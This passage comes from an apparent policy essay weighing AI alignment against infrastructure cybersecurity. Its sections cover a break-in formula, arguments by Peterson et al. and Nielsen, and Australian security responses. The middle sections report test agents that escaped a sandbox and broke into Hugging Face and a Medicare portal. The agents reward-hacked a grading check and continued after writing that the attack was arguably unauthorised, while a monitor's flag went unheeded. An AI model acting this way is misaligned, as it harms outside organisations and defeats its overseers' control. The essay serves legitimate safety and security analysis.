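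Alignment doesn't protect the town's pump from an agent that faithfully carries out an attacker's instructions. A commercial developer can train its model to refuse the attacker, but that doesn't help if a hostile government trains its own model, or if a criminal downloads one and retrains it to stop refusing. The agent then does what everyone in charge of it intends, so greater reliability makes it more dangerous to the town.

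A simple formula shows how the two kinds of protection interact:

$$B = p\,(H + mA)$$

*B* is the expected number of break-ins at a group of utilities in a year. *H* is the number of attempted break-ins by people, including those who use obedient agents. *A* is the number of agents that come across a controller while doing something else, and *m* is the share of them that try to get in. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Alignment lowers *m*, and basic security lowers *p*.

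Suppose people make 100 attempts to break into a controller, 1,000 AI agents come across it, 2% of them try to break in, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives 0.1 × (100 + 20) = 12 break-ins. Perfect alignment would leave 10, whereas halving the success rate would leave 6. Perfect alignment makes security work slightly less valuable, because halving the success rate then prevents 5 break-ins instead of 6. But if half of the agents tried to break in, there would be 60 break-ins, and halving the success rate would prevent 30 of them without perfect alignment and only 5 with it.

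These numbers are invented, but they show when the two investments could substitute for each other. If stray AI agents were the main danger, a utility that trusted AI companies to align them could sensibly spend less on security. In 2026, people were behind the known attacks on American water systems, so trusting AI companies was not a sensible reason to spend less.

### Security as a condition of AI safety

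In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann called trustworthy cybersecurity a prerequisite for their proposals to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. By AGI, they meant AI that exceeds human ability in all intellectual tasks.

They expected AGI to spread because, even if the first one were kept in an impenetrable box, other people would soon learn to build their own, and some would release them. A released AGI would often be able to find the flaw in a vulnerable computer and invent an attack. The only remaining limits on it would be the mechanisms that other systems use to enforce agreed rules, and those mechanisms are only as secure as the computers they run on. So they concluded that a world safe against AGI "would also be a world already safe against cyber attack."

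They thought most of the techniques for building such a world had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Their main example is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices that someone has explicitly given it. At a pumping station, a scheduling program might have permission to read the tank level and start the pump, but not to rewrite the PLC's program.

Peterson and colleagues saw adoption as the obstacle to secure systems. A multi-trillion-dollar software industry is already built on less secure foundations, and small projects can get away with poor security while attackers prefer bigger targets. They therefore wanted secure systems to grow gradually within existing ones, much as building codes require owners to add earthquake reinforcement when they renovate.

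They called capability-based upgrades to the electricity grid's software "by far the most urgent" of their recommendations. They cited an estimate from the insurer Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the American grid could cost up to $1 trillion, and they expected repairs to take months or arguably years. The grid specialists who, a year later, dismissed the possibility of a nationwide blackout would have disputed the scale of the danger. Still, concern about AGI had led these three to put the grid first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such concern diverted attention from critical infrastructure.

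They were also willing to take effort away from one kind of alignment, designing the goals of a single dominant AI. They thought this meant settling philosophical questions that people have argued about for thousands of years, and they preferred to rely on many AI systems that keep one another in check.

Their claim about a safe world is nearly true by definition if a "safe" world is one that can withstand anything a hostile AGI might try, including breaking into computers. But the world could also be safe from AGI because every AGI was well aligned, or because nobody had built one. In either case, an unskilled attacker could still open a dam's valve with a default password. The claim therefore depends on their assumption that AGI will spread and that some of it will be hostile.

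Security isn't enough by itself, because an AI that can't open a valve might still talk an operator into opening it. Peterson and colleagues accept that computer security alone misses some harms, such as those that arise when an agent benefits from misbehaving. They recommend combining it with five other techniques: choosing the agent carefully, inspecting how it works, explaining the request well, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. For an agent that schedules a water pump, this would mean telling it to keep water for the fire brigade, which is close to alignment, as well as denying it the power to empty the tank, which is security.

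They thought that after a massive attack, governments and companies would be more likely to panic and put money into entrenched techniques that "do not and cannot work" than to rebuild on better foundations. Those techniques count as best practice, and anything better looks too experimental for an emergency.

This warning is too harsh about the water sector's simplest problems. When Censys and EPA got water utilities to secure their control screens, ordinary logins removed most of the exposure. The warning is more convincing about attackers that can discover new flaws, because a strong password may not stop them. Peterson and colleagues expected software that could find such flaws while in contact with its target, and didn't think existing systems would survive it. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws in 2026. Existing systems have survived so far, though some were harmed.

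### Could alignment make the danger worse?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, believes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform people at virtually any mental task, could be catastrophic. But he thinks much alignment work speeds its arrival without making the world less vulnerable to it.

He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could destroy civilisation. A superintelligent system could help somebody discover it. The power the system gives its owner then matters more than whether it obeys them.

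Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they like. Christiano, the alignment researcher, developed it from the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped ChatGPT become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Anyone who wants a model without the restraints can remove them. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

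Nielsen calls alignment "a form of market-supplied safety". AI companies will pay for it because customers want well-behaved products, but there is no similar market for the protections that society needs once dangerous abilities spread. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. Securing water utilities' pumps, an example he doesn't discuss, would clearly build defensive capacity outside AI companies.

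Nielsen worries that alignment lowers the share of agents that misbehave (*m* in the formula above) but raises the number of people who attack with capable, obedient agents (*H*). Nobody knows which effect is larger. It is also hard to say how much later the race would have begun without polite chatbots, since companies had other reasons to build powerful models. Nielsen isn't proposing to leave AI unaligned. In a June 2025 postscript, he wrote that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

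### Agents that got into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a closed environment to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

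The agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This offers little reassurance to someone who runs a pump, because an agent that overwrites a set point while pursuing another goal does the same damage as a person who overwrites it deliberately.

Misaligned behaviour helped cause the break-in. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some carried on after writing in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI blames reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) and persistence with tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The break-in didn't improve their scores,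 because the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grading didn't include. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's test arrangements were a separate failure. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. It also left out safeguards that it uses with customers. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. People also missed chances to intervene. CyberScoop's news report on the incident, *OpenAI*, says a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June but the run continued.

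Security at the target also mattered, though the breach took more than guessing a password like "1111". The agents used previously unknown flaws, which ordinary updates couldn't have fixed. They also used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, a lapse that basic security could have prevented.

Most of this comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of May and June fell outside that period.

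A misconfigured test can cause a break-in even if the model follows its instructions, for example when somebody leaves a practice target connected to a real one. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Such an incident may be better evidence of how people set up the test than of the model's aims.

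The Australian case is smaller but clearer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine, a task unrelated to hacking, got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It retrieved public data along with non-public material that included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

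The same agent had just failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. This is close to the bottom row of the table above, since one system kept the misaligned agent out and the other didn't. Published accounts don't explain why the first attempt failed, so better security may not fully account for the difference. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the Medicare portal as a dated legacy system.

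The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the test setup contributed here too. These accounts include no report of an agent reaching a controller that runs physical equipment.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, with "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Security and alignment work can therefore draw on the same people inside an AI company. The pause also gives Nielsen some support, because if misalignment can halt training, progress on alignment helps it start again.

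### One portal gets repaired

In *AI Could Break Things*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues against treating AI policy as a contest in which one goal must lose. He suggests using alarm about AI to get old problems fixed. Someone who fears AI will help design a biological virus could campaign for better ventilation, which would also reduce ordinary flu. He makes the same argument about infrastructure security in his guest essay for the Center for AI Safety, where he hopes AI will be a "wake-up call".

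Australia provides the best example so far of a search for misaligned AI activity leading to security repairs in public infrastructure. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched billions of agent runs for other misaligned activity and had found the Medicare case by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. According to Information Age, staff saw the email the next day, had begun repairs and other security work by 14 September, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

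A search for misalignment led to additional security work on a government system, so the displacement rate in this case was slightly negative. The flaw existed before the agent found it, and a human intruder could have used it. However, analysts worked on it overnight, and nobody has reported what they would otherwise have been doing.

The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The government also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the government would speed up plans to retire vulnerable systems.

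The response was large for an incident that exposed no known personal data. By comparison, a breach at Origin Energy, the country's largest electricity and gas provider, exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000 current and former customers the same winter, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An AI agent's involvement probably made the Medicare case more alarming. But the government also owned the portal and was embarrassed that its own systems hadn't detected the intrusion, so AI may not explain the whole response.

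A 2024 audit found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, and the agency had already agreed to ten recommendations. A fair estimate of the agent's effect would exclude the improvements the agency was already going to make.

Governments can also order reviews more easily than repairs. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into AI-related cyber risks. Under the recommendations, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

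Peterson and colleagues would probably see some of their prediction here, since the official advice has been familiar. Australia's Department of Home Affairs advised agencies to respond to faster, AI-assisted attacks by fixing neglected fundamentals, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It pointed them to the Essential Eight, an existing government list of basic protections. Retiring an old system goes further than patching it, but it is a much smaller change than rebuilding software on capability-based foundations. It is unknown whether the familiar methods will keep out the next agent.

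### What has reached the utilities

The Australian Signals Directorate also advises infrastructure operators, in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, to name an executive accountable for AI risks and to accept occasional brief outages of internet-facing services so that staff can fix flaws faster. A town could tolerate such an outage at a pumping station if the tank was full and somebody could run the pump by hand. The guidance is mainly about people who attack with AI, so only part of it bears on alignment.

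Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER magazine that operators should treat the break-ins by AI agents as near-misses. He warned that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an attack and recover. Because AI agents escaped from their tests, he recommends basic security measures, including faster updates, device inventories, separate networks and backups.

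Simonovich also acknowledges that "almost no one has the budget or bandwidth to upgrade everything," and he expects many suppliers to secure their newer products and drop support for older ones. That could leave a small utility worse off. If the maker of its twenty-year-old PLC stops issuing fixes because AI has found too many flaws, the utility has to buy a new controller or protect the old one in some other way. Simonovich's company does business in this industry, and his article makes a recommendation but gives no figures to show that operators have spent more.

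AI companies are also giving defenders access to advanced models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the break-in and invited other defenders to apply. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion with help from its own open-source models, which suggests that AI can be useful to a skilled security team. But OpenAI's statements on the incident don't mention any water or power company joining the programme, and membership wouldn't show that a company had repaired anything. The Home Affairs advisory said that Australian agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that a badly governed AI system can give attackers new ways in, for instance if it has too much access.

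There seems to be no public record of a water or power utility receiving money, staff or repairs because of alarm about misaligned AI. A paid grant, a new hire, or a faster fall in the number of exposed controllers would be good evidence of this effect, particularly if the utility recorded the agent incidents as the reason. Some of this evidence may still appear, since utilities often set budgets a year ahead and most of the incidents became public only between July and September 2026.

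Even then, better tools and more alarm would have to reach whoever is responsible for the equipment. Newman notes in an essay for the Center for AI Safety that CISA has often needed subpoenas just to find out who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system, and that owners left most of the problems the agency detected unfixed that year.
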